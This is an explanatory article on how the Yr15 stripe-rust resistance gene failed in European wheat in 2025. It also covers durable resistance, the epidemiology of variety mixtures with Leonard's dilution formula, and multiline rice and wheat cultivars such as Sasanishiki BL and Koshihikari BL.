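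By 2025 a virulent race had far more wheat to infect. Niab's *Winter wheat yellow rust in spring 2025* (2025) estimates that varieties with Yr15 made up 58.7% of the UK's certified wheat seed. Another 30% came from varieties that Niab had not tested, and 11.3% from varieties known to lack the gene. These figures exclude farm-saved seed. By the formula above, a virulent race would have more than a twofold advantage per generation at that share, even if virulence reduced its fitness by 10%.

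The first signs appeared in late March 2025, when several supposedly resistant wheats had stripe rust in an unsprayed trial near Sunderland, in north-east England, according to AHDB's *Major winter wheat yellow rust resistance gene fails* (2025). AHDB told farmers in early April not to rely on its published ratings. Similar outbreaks followed in southern Scotland and then down the east coast as far as East Anglia. In May the national survey confirmed that the rust could infect a test variety carrying Yr15 and produce plenty of spores on it. The early warning and a dry spring helped farmers spray in time.

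Davis and colleagues sequenced two of the virulent samples and concluded that they had probably evolved from the Warrior group of races, which has dominated Europe since soon after its arrival in 2011. The mutation probably happened in late 2024, according to AHDB's *Large falls in winter wheat yellow rust disease resistance confirmed* (2025). But Watts reported in the farming magazine *CPM* that it was unclear whether the strain had developed in Britain or on the continent.

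AHDB normally calculates yellow rust ratings from three years of trials, but in 2025 it used only that year's results and published the ratings in August, months early. Farmers Weekly's *Popular wheat varieties see dramatic falls in yellow rust ratings* (2025) lists twelve winter wheats, of the 38 recommended, that lost between two and five points on the nine-point scale. Mayflower and Beowulf fell from 9 to 4, and KWS Dawsum, which supplied 13% of certified seed, fell from 9 to 5. About half the list stayed the same or lost no more than one point, partly because some varieties with Yr15 also had other effective genes. Thirteen varieties had been classed as resistant at the seedling stage, but AHDB expected virtually every variety on the next list to be susceptible at that stage.

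Growing more than one variety did not help if all of them relied on Yr15. Niab's bulletin includes a photograph of stripe rust in a Northumberland field sown with a blend of KWS Dawsum and Champion, which both carry the gene.

Replacing the gene takes much longer than losing it. About half of the wheat in British fields in 2026 was still vulnerable, and some 40% of the candidates for future recommended lists carried Yr15, according to Farmers Weekly's *Yellow rust resistance blamed on dominant wheat varieties* (2026). Breeders need about ten years to produce a variety, so they started work on those candidates when the gene still looked safe. Jones (2026) reported in *Cereals 2026* that merchants expected more seed of resistant feed wheats for autumn 2026. Researchers are also looking for new genes in old landraces. The virulent strain survived the winter, and 34 of the first 56 rust samples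 that the survey received in 2026 came from varieties with Yr15, according to Niab's *Wheat rusts* (2026). That proportion does not measure how common the strain is, because people mostly send in leaves from crops that worry them.

### Spread across Europe

Researchers could follow the new strain closely because a European project, IPMorama, had already planted Mariboss, a variety with Yr15, at more than 80 official trial sites in autumn 2024. The plants served as sentinels: rust on their leaves would show that virulence had arrived. By summer 2026 observers had recorded the virulence in 13 countries, from Ireland to Hungary, according to the Global Rust Reference Center's *Onwards spread of Yr15-virulence in Europe in 2026* (2026). Laboratory confirmation was still pending for Norway, Poland, Hungary and Austria, but every sample from Yr15 wheat in the sentinel plots in 2025 had proved virulent.

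The centre calls the strain the Champion race, after the wheat variety. In greenhouse tests it caused more disease than other races on a wide range of wheats. Researchers do not yet know whether it can overcome further resistance genes or is just more vigorous. Either would help explain its rapid spread, so the large area of Yr15 wheat may not have been the only cause.

Countries differed greatly in how much they relied on Yr15. The Global Rust Reference Center tested more than 120 leading varieties from seven European countries and found "big differences", though its report, *Wheat vulnerability to yellow rust in Europe in 2026* (2026), does not give a figure for each country. Australian varieties do not carry the gene, according to GRDC, Australia's grain research body. In California about 80% of the wheat area carries Yr15, but always together with a second gene, Yr5. Chen's *Stripe Rust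 Update and Special Notes on Yr5 and Yr15* (2025) explains that American researchers had urged breeders to release the two only as a pair. Chen knew of one US variety with Yr15 alone, and his laboratory had found no US rust virulent to either gene in samples going back to 1968. He therefore did not expect the European race to be an immediate threat to varieties with both genes, but warned that local mutations could still produce one.

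From March to June 2026, IPMorama and a related network, RustWatch, ran a Europe-wide campaign to track the Champion race and other rusts. They asked people in the wheat industry to report infections through an app, starting with rust that had survived the winter. The centre also tested varieties farmers had sown the previous autumn, so that advisers could tell before the main rust season which crops were at risk.

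### What counts as durable resistance

Roy Johnson, a plant pathologist in Cambridge, gave the standard definition of durable resistance around 1980. Resistance is durable if it has stayed effective through long and widespread use in an environment that favours the disease. The definition does not depend on how many genes are involved or how they work, so breeders can apply it without settling those questions. Resistance must meet all three conditions. Yr17, for example, had been in commercial varieties for almost twenty years before anyone found virulence, but this did not show that it was durable, because farmers had never grown it on a large area.

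Breeders cannot apply Johnson's definition to a new gene, and a good record does not guarantee that a gene will keep working. Yr15 had resisted a worldwide collection of more than 3,000 rust samples, but such tests can only show that a gene works against races that already exist. Researchers have therefore studied the genes that lasted to find out what they have in common.

The resistance gene Lr34 has been in wheat varieties for about a century. It slows leaf rust, stripe rust, stem rust and powdery mildew in adult plants, but rarely stops any of them completely. It codes for a protein that moves substances across cell membranes, not for a receptor that recognises a fungal protein, so a mutant fungus cannot escape it simply by losing such a protein.

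A mutant also has less to gain from overcoming partial resistance. If every plant has a gene that blocks 30% of infections, a strain that overcame it completely would spread about 1.4 times as fast as its rivals (1/0.7). With a gene that blocks every infection, the rivals could not reproduce at all. In *Sustainable deployment of QTLs conferring quantitative resistance to crops*, Bourget, Chaumont and colleagues (2014) simulated a fungus gradually adapting to a single plant whose resistance reduced both the fungus's rate of reproduction and the number of lesions the plant could carry. Resistance lasted longest when any mutation that increased one of these reduced the other. Without this trade-off, resistance that reduced only reproduction lasted longer than resistance that reduced both. In this model, then, adding more kinds of partial resistance does not always make resistance last longer.

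Sr2 also gives adult plants partial resistance, mainly to stem rust. The American breeder Edgar McFadden transferred it from emmer to bread wheat in the early twentieth century, and breeders around the world have used it ever since. It still slows Ug99, a stem rust race that overcame many stronger genes. On its own it gives too little protection in a severe epidemic, so breeders usually combine it with other genes. Those genes may have helped it last, and its mechanism is less well understood than that of Lr34.

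The barley gene mlo is harder to fit into this pattern, because it is a single gene that gives almost complete protection against powdery mildew. The normal version, Mlo, codes for a membrane protein that the fungus needs to enter the plant's cells, and mlo is a broken copy. German researchers produced one with X-rays in 1942, and others later found a natural version in Ethiopian landraces. European farmers have grown mlo varieties since about 1980, on much of their spring barley land. To overcome mlo, the fungus would have to find another way into the cell, which is probably much harder than losing a protein. Early mlo plants developed dead spots on their leaves and yielded less, side effects that breeders spent years reducing.

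Even mlo needs monitoring. Hubbard and Nellist mention more mildew than expected on mlo varieties in Scottish trials in 2023, and AHDB's *United Kingdom Cereal Pathogen Virulence Survey (UKCPVS)* lists plans to test four barley mildew samples after unusual observations in 2022 and 2023. These reports do not show that a race has overcome the gene. Stress can also temporarily weaken the protection, for example when rain follows a drought.

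### Resistance hidden behind a major gene

A strong major gene can also make a crop more vulnerable in the long run. J. E. van der Plank, a South African plant pathologist, described this effect in 1963 and named it the Vertifolia effect, after a potato variety with major genes against late blight. When the blight pathogen overcame those genes, Vertifolia had very little partial resistance left.

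While a major gene keeps every plant free of disease, the breeder cannot see which plants also have good partial resistance. The genes for partial resistance may then disappear by chance over several rounds of crossing, or the breeder may unknowingly discard them while selecting for yield. The loss goes unnoticed until a race of the pathogen arrives that can overcome the major gene.

The failure of Yr15 showed that a major gene can mask large differences in varieties' other resistance. Champion, LG Typhoon, Mayflower and KWS Palladium had all shown 0.0% infection when the national survey (UKCPVS) tested them in the field against five strains of stripe rust. Of the twelve wheats whose resistance ratings fell by at least two points in 2025, eight had previously shared the top rating of 9. Their new ratings ranged from 4 for Mayflower and Beowulf to 7 for LG Astronomer. The gap may widen, because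 the new strain had not reached every trial. Yr17 had masked a similar difference between the sister varieties Hussar and Brigadier. Once virulent rust was common, Hussar had a moderate rating of 5, while Brigadier, the more popular of the two in Britain, had the lowest possible rating of 1.

These cases are good evidence that major genes hide differences in partial resistance, but weaker evidence that breeding varieties that carry these genes causes partial resistance to decline. To show a decline, researchers would have to test varieties from before and after breeders adopted the gene against a pathogen race that can overcome it. Vertifolia may have been susceptible because its parents were.

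Breeders can reduce the problem by testing young lines against a race that overcomes the major gene, if one exists, or by removing the gene from some of their breeding material. Both take extra work. Breeders can now test lines carrying Yr15 against the Champion race, which overcomes that gene, and the Global Rust Reference Center recommends that they keep testing new wheats against this race.

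## How mixing resistant and susceptible plants slows an epidemic

Farmers can still get some use from failed resistance genes by mixing varieties that are susceptible to different races of a pathogen, because each race can then infect only some of the plants. The Northumberland blend of two Yr15 wheats did not meet this condition. Mundt (2002), in *Use of Multiline Cultivars and Cultivar Mixtures for Disease Management*, warns that a mixture of randomly chosen varieties will not necessarily control disease.

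Some of the benefit of a mixture comes simply from having fewer susceptible plants. If half the plants are immune, half the field stays healthy even if mixing does nothing to protect the rest. *Epidemiology in Mixed Host Populations* (Garrett and Mundt, 1999) therefore compares disease in a mixture with the average for the same varieties grown alone, weighted by their shares of the mixture, and counts only a reduction below that average as an effect of mixing.

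### Dilution and Leonard's formula

Most of the effect usually comes from dilution. When resistant plants replace some of the susceptible ones, the remaining susceptible plants stand further apart, and fewer spores from one land on another. In 1969 K. J. Leonard, who studied stem rust in mixed plantings of oats, expressed this as a formula.

Suppose that disease is scarce and that each infection in a pure stand of the susceptible variety produces R new ones per generation. In the mixture, a share m of the plants is susceptible and the rest are immune. If spores land at random, each infection now produces only mR new ones. After n generations, the disease on a susceptible plant in the mixture, relative to one in the pure stand, is

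(mR)ⁿ / Rⁿ = mⁿ

The daily growth rate follows from this. If a generation takes T days and disease in the pure stand grows at a rate r per day, then R = e^(rT). In the mixture the growth per generation is m × e^(rT), and taking logarithms and dividing by T gives

r(mixture) = r + (1/T) ln m

Since m is less than 1, ln m is negative and the epidemic slows. With m = 1/4 and T = 10 days, the rate drops by 0.14 per day. For a rust with R = 35, the disease would double about every 3.2 days instead of every two. After six generations, a susceptible plant in the mixture would have (1/4)⁶, or about 1/4,000, of the disease it would have in a pure stand.

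Real mixtures reduce disease much less than this, partly because many spores land on the plant that produced them. Resistant neighbours give no protection against such autoinfection. If a fraction a of the spores stays on the same plant and the rest land at random, the factor per generation is a + (1 − a)m instead of m. With a = 1/2 and m = 1/4, the factor is 0.625. After six generations the mixture has 0.625⁶, or about 6%, of the disease in the pure stand. That is still a large reduction, but it leaves more than 200 times as much disease as the simple formula predicts.

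Dilution usually delays an epidemic without preventing it, because disease declines only if mR is below 1. *The effect of spatial scales on the reproductive fitness of plant pathogens* (Mikaberidze, Mundt and Bonhoeffer, 2014) estimates R for stripe rust in large wheat fields at 38 and 65, based on two field experiments. By Leonard's formula, a farmer would have to cut the share of susceptible plants below 3% in the first case and 2% in the second to stop the disease from spreading.

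### When disease is no longer scarce

Leonard's formula holds only while most of the leaf area is healthy. Later, more spores land on tissue that is already diseased, which slows the epidemic in the pure stand first. The table gives an example in which R is 8, half the plants in the mixture are immune, and 0.1% of the susceptible leaf area is infected at the start. It assumes logistic growth, in which disease spreads more slowly as the share of healthy leaf shrinks.

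| Generations | Susceptible leaf infected, pure stand | Susceptible leaf infected, mixture | Mixture relative to pure stand | Leonard's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 0.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 1.6% | 26% | 25% |
| 3 | 33.9% | 6.0% | 18% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 80.4% | 20.4% | 25% | 6% |
| 5 | 97.0% | 50.6% | 52% | 3% |
| 6 | 99.6% | 80.4% | 81% | 1.6% |

A researcher scoring this trial would find 82% less disease in the mixture than in the pure stand after three generations, but only 19% less after six. Even so, the mixture reaches 80% infection two generations later than the pure stand. For a fungus with a ten-day cycle, that is a delay of 20 days, during which the crop may ripen.

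Mundt describes a trial of wheat stem rust by Alexander and colleagues that fits this pattern. In plots with 40% susceptible plants, the reduction in disease would have been 75% under unlimited growth but only 26% under logistic growth, which was very close to what they found. The effect of mixing also varies from year to year. In *Host frequency and density effects on powdery mildew and yield in mixtures*, Finckh, Gacek and Wolfe (1999) report that it reduced mildew on susceptible barley by 33% to 71%.

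### Testing the formula on rice

Koizumi and Kato tested Leonard's relation on leaf blast in *Effect of Mixed Plantings of Susceptible and Resistant Rice Cultivars* (1987). Koizumi gives more detail in a chapter of *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, edited by Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001). In a nursery, the researchers mixed a susceptible variety with a resistant one, reducing the susceptible share in steps from the whole stand to one twelfth. The infection rate fell in line with ln m. They then planted diseased seedlings at the centre of each plot in a paddy field and counted lesions outwards from there. The epidemic grew more slowly in the mixtures, again roughly as Leonard's relation predicts.

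Koizumi and Kato used a constant, c, as the multiplier of ln m instead of setting it to 1/T. Their results therefore support the logarithmic shape of the relation more strongly than the size of the reduction. In a logarithmic relation, cutting the share of susceptible plants from all to half lowers the epidemic's rate by the same amount as cutting it from half to a quarter.

### Barriers, induced resistance and the canopy

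Resistant plants can also act as barriers by catching spores before they reach susceptible plants. Burdon and Chilvers (1977), in *Controlled environment experiments on epidemic rates of barley mildew in different mixtures*, separated this effect from dilution by mixing barley with wheat, which barley mildew cannot infect. Most of the slowdown came from having fewer barley plants. The wheat intercepted too few spores to matter much, although the trend suggested that interception might matter if immune plants greatly outnumbered susceptible ones. Koizumi considers barriers more important in rice, where resistant plants also obstruct spores moving up from the lower leaves. Blast on the upper leaves is an important source of infection for the panicles, which bear the grain.

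A third mechanism, induced resistance, begins when a spore lands on a plant that it cannot infect. This triggers defences that may also stop a race that could otherwise infect the plant, so the mechanism helps only if several races are present. Mundt reports that induced resistance accounted for about 30% of the reduction in stripe rust in one field study of wheat mixtures. In barley mildew, according to Garrett and Mundt, it contributed more towards the end of the epidemic, because different races then occurred together more often on the same leaves. In rice, though, it protects only the leaves on which the failed spores landed, and panicles respond only to a heavy dose of spores. Koizumi therefore considers it less important than dilution and barriers.

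Mixing can also change conditions within the crop. Most fungal spores need moisture to infect, and plants that stand above shorter neighbours may dry faster after rain or dew. This may have contributed to the success of the rice mixtures in Yunnan, China, where farmers planted tall varieties among shorter ones. The height and leaf position of neighbouring plants can also alter how far splashing raindrops carry some diseases.

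Competition between plants can reduce or increase disease in a mixture. In some wheat mixtures, resistant plants grew extra shoots and took up space that diseased plants left free, which accounted for much of the fall in stripe rust. Occasionally, though, the susceptible variety was the stronger competitor, and the mixture had more disease than the average of its components.

### Plant size, lesions and the distance spores travel

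Leonard's formula suggests which diseases mixtures should control best. The pathogen should go through many generations in a season, and most of its spores should leave the plant that produced them. Garrett and Mundt rated several diseases on five traits that favour mixtures:

| Disease | Small plants | Spores spread widely | Small lesions | Short generations | Strains specialise on certain varieties |
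|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rice blast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wheat powdery mildew | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Wheat leaf rust | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wheat stripe rust | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Potato late blight | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Septoria leaf blotch of wheat | Yes | No | No | No | No |

Mixing is less effective when plants are large, because a spore is more likely to land on the plant it came from. It is also less effective against diseases with expanding lesions, which take over more of the same plant without spores. In a controlled comparison of two wheat rusts, mixing reduced leaf rust, whose lesions stay small, about twice as much as stripe rust, whose lesions spread along the leaf.

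Autoinfection can be considerable even in a crop with small plants. Ashizawa, Sasahara and colleagues (2007), in *Lesion-based analysis of leaf blast suppression in mixture of rice cultivar*, studied mixtures of a rice variety and its resistant near-isogenic line. They calculated that autoinfections outnumbered infections from other plants by 1.3 to 1 in an equal mixture, and by 1.4 to 1 when three quarters of the plants were resistant.

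For the same reason, fine mixing usually works better than planting each variety in blocks. In a block of one variety, most spores that leave a plant land on another they can infect, so the block behaves like one large plant. Random mixtures of two sorghum varieties controlled two leaf diseases better than alternating rows did, and Mundt cites similar results for wheat stripe rust. Block size makes little difference, however, if the epidemic starts from a single point. A likely reason is that the healthy leaf tissue around that point soon runs out, so further spread depends on spores that travel beyond the block.

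These traits are only a rough guide, because nobody knows how much weight to give each one. Potatoes are large plants, yet mixtures have reduced late blight in Peru and the United States.

### How many varieties, and in what proportions

Adding varieties helps only if they are susceptible to different races. The model of mixtures by Mikaberidze and colleagues covers n varieties in equal shares and n strains of a pathogen, each adapted to one variety. Let s be a strain's infection rate on the other varieties, as a share of its rate on its own. Each infection then produces

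(1 + (n − 1)s) / n

times as many new ones as in a pure stand of the variety to which the strain is adapted. If s is zero, this is simply 1/n. If s is 0.2, the factor is 0.6 for two varieties, 0.4 for four and 0.3 for eight. The eighth variety therefore adds much less protection than the second. In practice, variety mixtures usually have two to four components, because each variety has to be worth growing on its own.

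Mixing works less well when varieties differ only in partial resistance. Garrett and Mundt give an approximate factor of m + (1 − m)z per generation, where z is the susceptibility of the more resistant variety relative to the other. If z is close to 1, mixing has almost no effect. The more resistant variety may also get more disease than it would if grown alone, because its neighbours shed more spores. Newton and Thomas (1993), in *The Interaction of Either an Effective or a Defeated Major Gene*, combined two partially resistant barleys with a third variety that had either complete resistance or a defeated major gene. The mixtures yielded more than the average of their components but had no less mildew, and in one trial significantly more.

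Growers may not need equal proportions. Newton and Skelsey (2023), in *Understanding the effect of component proportions on disease control in two-component cultivar*, sowed three pairs of spring barley varieties near Dundee, Scotland, in proportions from 95:5 to 50:50 and back. The disease was scald, which spreads by rain splash. Compared with the weighted average of the two varieties grown alone, average disease was lower by:

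- 25% at 95:5
- 35% at 90:10
- 49% at 80:20
- 58% at 65:35

Even a small admixture seemed to help, which would let farmers keep most of the field in the variety that sells best. But the percentage reductions at such extreme ratios are sensitive to small scoring errors. Waggon alone had 0.59% infection and its partner Optic had 12.5%, so the expected level for 95% Waggon and 5% Optic was only about 1.2%. A difference of 0.3 percentage points, which is hard to judge by eye, would appear as a 25% reduction. Two of the six mixtures at 95:5 had slightly more disease than expected.

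### Why small plots understate the effect

Most trials compare mixtures with pure stands in small neighbouring plots. The susceptible pure stands produce many spores, some of which drift into the mixtures. Dilution slows the multiplication of disease within a plot, but it cannot prevent infections from spores that keep arriving from neighbouring plots. This interference affects fungicides and partial resistance less, because they can also lengthen the latent period or reduce the number of spores that each lesion sheds.

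Researchers often add to the problem by spraying plots with large doses of spores to make sure disease appears. The epidemic then starts further down the table above, with few generations left before the leaves fill with disease. Two studies of tree rusts show how much trial design may matter. Mixing five or six willow clones reduced rust by at least half in naturally infected plots of half a hectare or more. Mixing three poplar clones reduced it by 10% or less for most of the season in heavily inoculated plots of 2.8 by 3 metres.

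Spores from outside can overwhelm a mixture on a farm too. In one part of Ecuador, where farmers grow potatoes all year, mixing had no visible effect on late blight. It worked better at another site in the country, further from commercial potato fields. If a whole region adopts mixtures, each field should receive fewer spores from its neighbours, which may partly explain why East Germany's barley mixtures did so well.

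Another reason to expect better results on a large scale is that an epidemic can speed up as it spreads. If the number of spores falls by a constant percentage with every metre from the source, the edge of the epidemic advances at a constant speed. But wind can lift spores above the crop and carry some of them a long way. The number of spores at distance x then follows a power law, proportional to 1/xᵇ, and the edge advances at a speed of rx/b, which increases with distance.

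In the table's example, with a ten-day generation, r is 0.21 per day in the pure stand and 0.14 in the mixture. If disease spread at a constant speed, it would always be 1.5 times as far out in the pure stand as in the mixture. With a power law and b = 3, disease that started at the same distance from the source in both would be twice as far out in the pure stand after 30 days and four times as far after 60. A plot a few metres wide is too small to show this growing difference.

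The evidence that stripe rust accelerates is fairly good. Mikaberidze, Mundt and Bonhoeffer found that a power law closely fitted the spread of the disease in both their data sets, with b close to 3 in one, while a constant percentage decline fitted poorly. Mundt reports that epidemics accelerated over 33 metres of wheat, more so in a pure stand than in a mixture. It is less certain that mixtures control disease better on whole farms, because replicated trials on that scale are rarely affordable. Mundt also warns that failures of large schemes often go unpublished, so people tend to hear about the ones that worked.

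### Neighbours that change a plant's susceptibility

All these mechanisms involve spores, but a healthy neighbour can also change how susceptible a plant is. In *Plant neighbour-modulated susceptibility to pathogens in intraspecific mixtures*, Pélissier, Buendia and colleagues (2021) grew rice and durum wheat beside different varieties of the same crop, and infected the plants by hand in conditions that stopped the disease from spreading. How diseased some plants became depended on their neighbour. According to a commentary by Bancal (2021), *Plant–plant communication in variety mixtures plays on disease susceptibility and immunity*, the signal involved interaction between the plants below ground, and healthy neighbours altered the activity of immunity genes after infection.

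Pélissier, Ballini and colleagues (2023) tested 201 pairs in a larger greenhouse experiment, using blast on rice and leaf rust on wheat. In *The genetic identity of neighboring plants in intraspecific mixtures modulates disease susceptibility*, they report that the neighbour had a significant effect in 23 pairs, or 11%. In all ten of the affected wheat pairs, the neighbour reduced susceptibility, by up to 88%. In rice, it increased susceptibility in 11 pairs, by up to 67%, and reduced it in only two. Neither the neighbour's own susceptibility nor the genetic distance between the two plants explained the results, so breeders cannot yet identify good partners without testing them.

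The rice results conflict with field results, in which mixing usually reduces blast. Dilution may outweigh the harm that neighbours do, in which case avoiding bad pairs could make rice mixtures work even better. No one has yet shown how large the effect is in a farmer's field.

### Diseases against which mixtures do little

Mixtures have given relatively weak control of bacterial blights of rice and beans, which spread mainly by rain splash over short distances. They have reduced septoria leaf blotch of wheat in some cases and increased it in others. They have little effect on eyespot of wheat, which spreads from the soil. In the three studies that Mundt cites, the largest reduction in eyespot severity was 13%, and several others were too small to distinguish from chance.

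Some soil diseases are exceptions. Equal mixtures of susceptible and resistant wheat had about a third fewer plants infected with soilborne mosaic virus, probably because the resistant plants did not release virus-carrying spores of the microbe that spreads it. A mixture can also protect yield without reducing disease. When a root rot attacked mixed soybeans, the resistant plants grew enough to make up for losses of up to 35% among their susceptible neighbours. The mixtures yielded as much as resistant soybeans alone at four of six sites.

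When insects spread a disease, the effect of a mixture depends on how long they must feed to infect a plant. Aphids must feed for several hours to infect oats with yellow dwarf virus. In a mixture of susceptible and resistant oats, they moved more often and spent less time on each plant, and the disease fell to about the level of the resistant variety. Leafhoppers need to feed only briefly to infect maize with the microbe that causes corn stunt. Growing maize among beans greatly reduced the number of leafhoppers, but just as many maize plants became diseased, perhaps because each insect visited more of them.

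## Multiline cultivars of oats, wheat, rice and coffee

Two breeders developed the idea of multilines to mix resistance genes without growing an uneven crop. In 1952 Neal Jensen, who bred oats at Cornell University, proposed varieties made up of several lines that looked alike and ripened together but differed in other genes, including those for disease resistance. Norman Borlaug, who bred wheat in Mexico for the Rockefeller Foundation, described a more exact method in a 1959 paper. He wanted to breed different resistance genes into copies of one good wheat, mix the copies, and adjust the blend as surveys found new rust races.

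### How breeders make a multiline

Borlaug's method depends on backcrossing. The breeder crosses a good variety with a plant that has a useful resistance gene, then crosses the offspring with the good variety again, and repeats this for several generations. Each cross halves the share of DNA that comes from the donor of the gene. After n backcrosses, the average share left is

(1/2)ⁿ⁺¹

which is 1.6% after five backcrosses and 0.8% after six. The DNA next to the resistance gene disappears more slowly, because the breeder keeps choosing plants that carry the gene.

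About half the seedlings from each backcross inherit the resistance gene, so the breeder has to find out which ones. *Breeding of a Blast Resistant Multiline Variety of Rice, Sasanishiki BL* (Abe, 2004) describes how a research station in Miyagi, northern Japan, did this for Sasanishiki, a popular rice. Breeders sprayed the seedlings with a strain of the blast fungus that the gene could stop, and kept the plants that stayed healthy. After the last backcross, they let the plants pollinate themselves and selected until each line bred true. They did this separately for each resistance gene.

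The finished lines are close to Sasanishiki but not identical to it. Abe compared seven of them with Sasanishiki on ten traits, such as ripening date and grain weight, and found significant differences in 6 of the 70 comparisons. Three or four would be expected by chance, and Abe judged the differences too small to cause trouble in practice.

### Clean crops and dirty crops

Breeders disagree about how much disease a multiline should allow. In *コシヒカリ新潟BLの開発とその利用*, Kasaneyama (2018) uses the usual names for the two designs, "clean crop" and "dirty crop". Every line in a clean crop resists all the pathogen races known in the area, while a dirty crop includes some susceptible plants.

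A clean crop gives the best protection at first. But existing races cannot live on it, so a new race that can attack one of the lines has no competition. A dirty crop gives up some protection to keep the old races alive, because breeders hope these will hold back the new one.

This works only if virulence slows the fungus's multiplication. Suppose 30% of the plants are susceptible to every race, and two lines with different resistance genes make up 35% each. An ordinary race can infect 30% of the plants, and a race that overcomes one of the two genes can infect 65%. If spores land at random, the new race gains on the old one by a factor of 65/30, or about 2.2, in each generation. To cancel that advantage, virulence would have to cut the new race's multiplication on all plants by 54%. Ishikawa (2024), in the thesis *イネいもち病菌レースの動態解明によるコシヒカリマルチラインの永続的利用技術の開発*, found a similar threshold in a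 model of rice blast, where the new race spread if it multiplied at least half as fast as the old one.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of this disadvantage for the blast fungus. The Japanese geneticist Kiyosawa also warned that a blend able to keep the races in balance might need too many susceptible plants to control the disease. A dirty crop can therefore slow a new race but may not stop it, so breeders still need spare lines, or so many lines in the blend that losing one matters little.

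### Oats and wheat

Iowa State University released the first multiline oats in 1968 to control crown rust. *New Multiline Oats* (Frey, Browning and Grindeland, 1970) presented them as a way out of the boom-and-bust cycle. Iowa had reason to worry about uniformity, since a single variety, Clinton, had covered 95% of the state's oat land in 1948, according to the National Oat Conference's *1968 Oat Newsletter* (1969). The breeders used a Clinton-type oat as the parent for their midseason multilines and made a separate early series.

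The Iowa multilines were dirty crops, since the breeders let some races attack some of the lines. The breeders showed that a public programme could produce multilines regularly and that farmers would grow them. But Iowa farmers were replacing oats with soybeans, so there was less and less reason to fund such laborious oat breeding.

Wheat breeders had already tried Borlaug's idea in Colombia, where the Rockefeller Foundation helped run the national wheat programme. Miramar 63, released in 1963, was a blend of ten lines. Rust soon overcame some of them, and the breeders replaced them in a new version, Miramar 65. Borlaug had intended such replacements, but Miramar 63 showed how soon a blend might need them. Dutch breeders later released a wheat multiline called Tumult.

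Indian researchers tested seven experimental multilines based on the wheat Kalyansona against leaf rust. The share of susceptible plants in the multilines ranged from none to 70%. At the peak of the epidemic, rust severity was 87% on Kalyansona and between 6% and 35% on the multilines. The multilines had 32% to 90% less rust than the average of their component lines grown alone, depending on the blend and the date.

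The most successful wheat multilines came from Washington State. They were club wheats, a small speciality crop with short, dense ears and soft grain that suits cakes and biscuits. Breeders released Crew in the early 1980s to control stripe rust, and later released Rely, which occupied 76% of the state's club wheat area in 1998.

### Sasanishiki BL

Koizumi, in the volume edited by Mew and colleagues, explains that Japanese rice breeders took up multilines after blast overcame many varieties with single resistance genes within several years of their release. Breeders in Miyagi made their first crosses with Sasanishiki in 1977 and had nine lines by 1986. In 1994 they registered the four lines that most resembled Sasanishiki, and in 1995 farmers began growing a blend of three of them, called Sasanishiki BL.

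The prefecture allowed only registered farmers to grow Sasanishiki BL, in groups, and required them to buy new seed every year to keep the proportions right. They sprayed once against blast, when the panicles emerged, instead of the usual four or five times. In 1995 Sasanishiki BL had less leaf blast than ordinary varieties at nearly all of 16 locations, even though farmers had sprayed only the ordinary varieties against it. The comparison came from farmers' fields rather than a controlled trial, and blast was light in the years that followed.

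Koizumi pooled the results of controlled trials in Japan, some with near-isogenic lines and some with ordinary varieties, always in equal proportions. Compared with the average of their components grown alone, the mixtures had:

- 52% less leaf blast
- 26% less panicle blast
- 9.2% more yield

The effect on leaf blast varied widely between trials, from a 97% reduction to a 51% increase. Mixtures of ten lines reduced leaf blast by an average of 74% and panicle blast by 41%, compared with 48% and 24% for mixtures of two. Most trials used small plots under heavy natural infection, which tends to understate how well a mixture controls blast on a farm. Panicle blast is harder to control than leaf blast because races that cannot infect a plant's leaves can sometimes infect its panicles.

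Koizumi's group also compared mixtures with fungicide. A mixture with 50% resistant plants matched the sprayed crop for leaf blast but had more panicle blast. A mixture with 75% resistant plants matched the sprayed crop for both.

Sasanishiki BL covered 5,453 hectares in Miyagi in 1997, about 1,400 around the end of the decade and 524 in 2002. The area shrank because shoppers had come to prefer stickier rice and Sasanishiki itself was going out of fashion, not because the multiline's resistance had collapsed. Abe calls this the biggest problem with multilines, because a variety that is popular when the crossing starts may be out of date by the time the lines are ready.

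Abe also found that replacing lines was difficult and expensive once the crop covered a large area, and suggested mixing all seven available lines and keeping the blend unchanged. *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022) reports that Miyagi did this from 2008 to 2014 without any outbreaks. But the crop typically covered only about 300 hectares, so the fungus had little chance to adapt to it. Farmers no longer grow Sasanishiki BL.

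### Koshihikari BL in Niigata

Niigata, a prefecture on the Sea of Japan, used the same method on a far larger scale. Its main rice, Koshihikari, comes from a cross made in 1944, according to the review *Koshihikari*. It tastes good and sells at a high price, and by 2004 it covered 82% of the prefecture's rice land. But it is very susceptible to blast.

Breeders developed a multiline of Koshihikari instead of replacing it with a new resistant variety. A new rice would have needed a large supply, a well-known name and a good price all at once, whereas a multiline could keep the Koshihikari brand, as Ishizaki (2010) explains in *新潟県における「コシヒカリ新潟BLシリーズ」の開発と普及*. Breeders made the first crosses in 1986 and eventually produced thirteen lines, of which farmers have grown seven.

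In 2003 Niigata Prefecture compared the multiline with ordinary Koshihikari in 15 districts. Panicle blast affected 6.5% of the multiline plants and 15.8% of the ordinary ones, although farmers had sprayed the multiline an average of 0.5 times and ordinary Koshihikari 1.9 times. Ishizaki, Matsui and Harasawa (2005) found no significant difference between the two in yield, grain quality or taste. After two years of demonstrations in hundreds of fields, the prefecture switched its Koshihikari seed supply to the multiline in 2005, on about 94,000 hectares.

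Koshihikari BL is a dirty crop. Two lines that the common races can infect always make up 30% of the seed, with the resistance genes Pia (10%) and Pii (20%). Two resistant lines supply the other 70%, and the prefecture changes them on a schedule:

| Years | Genes in the resistant lines | Share of the seed |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2007 | Pita-2 and Piz | 50% and 20% |
| 2008–2009 | Pib and Piz | 50% and 20% |
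| 2010 | Pita-2 and Pib | 35% each |
| 2011–2013 | Piz and Piz-t | 35% each |
| 2014–2015 | Pita-2 and Piz-t | 35% each |
| 2016–2018 | Piz and Pit | 35% each |
| 2019–2021 | Pita-2 and Piz-t | 35% each |

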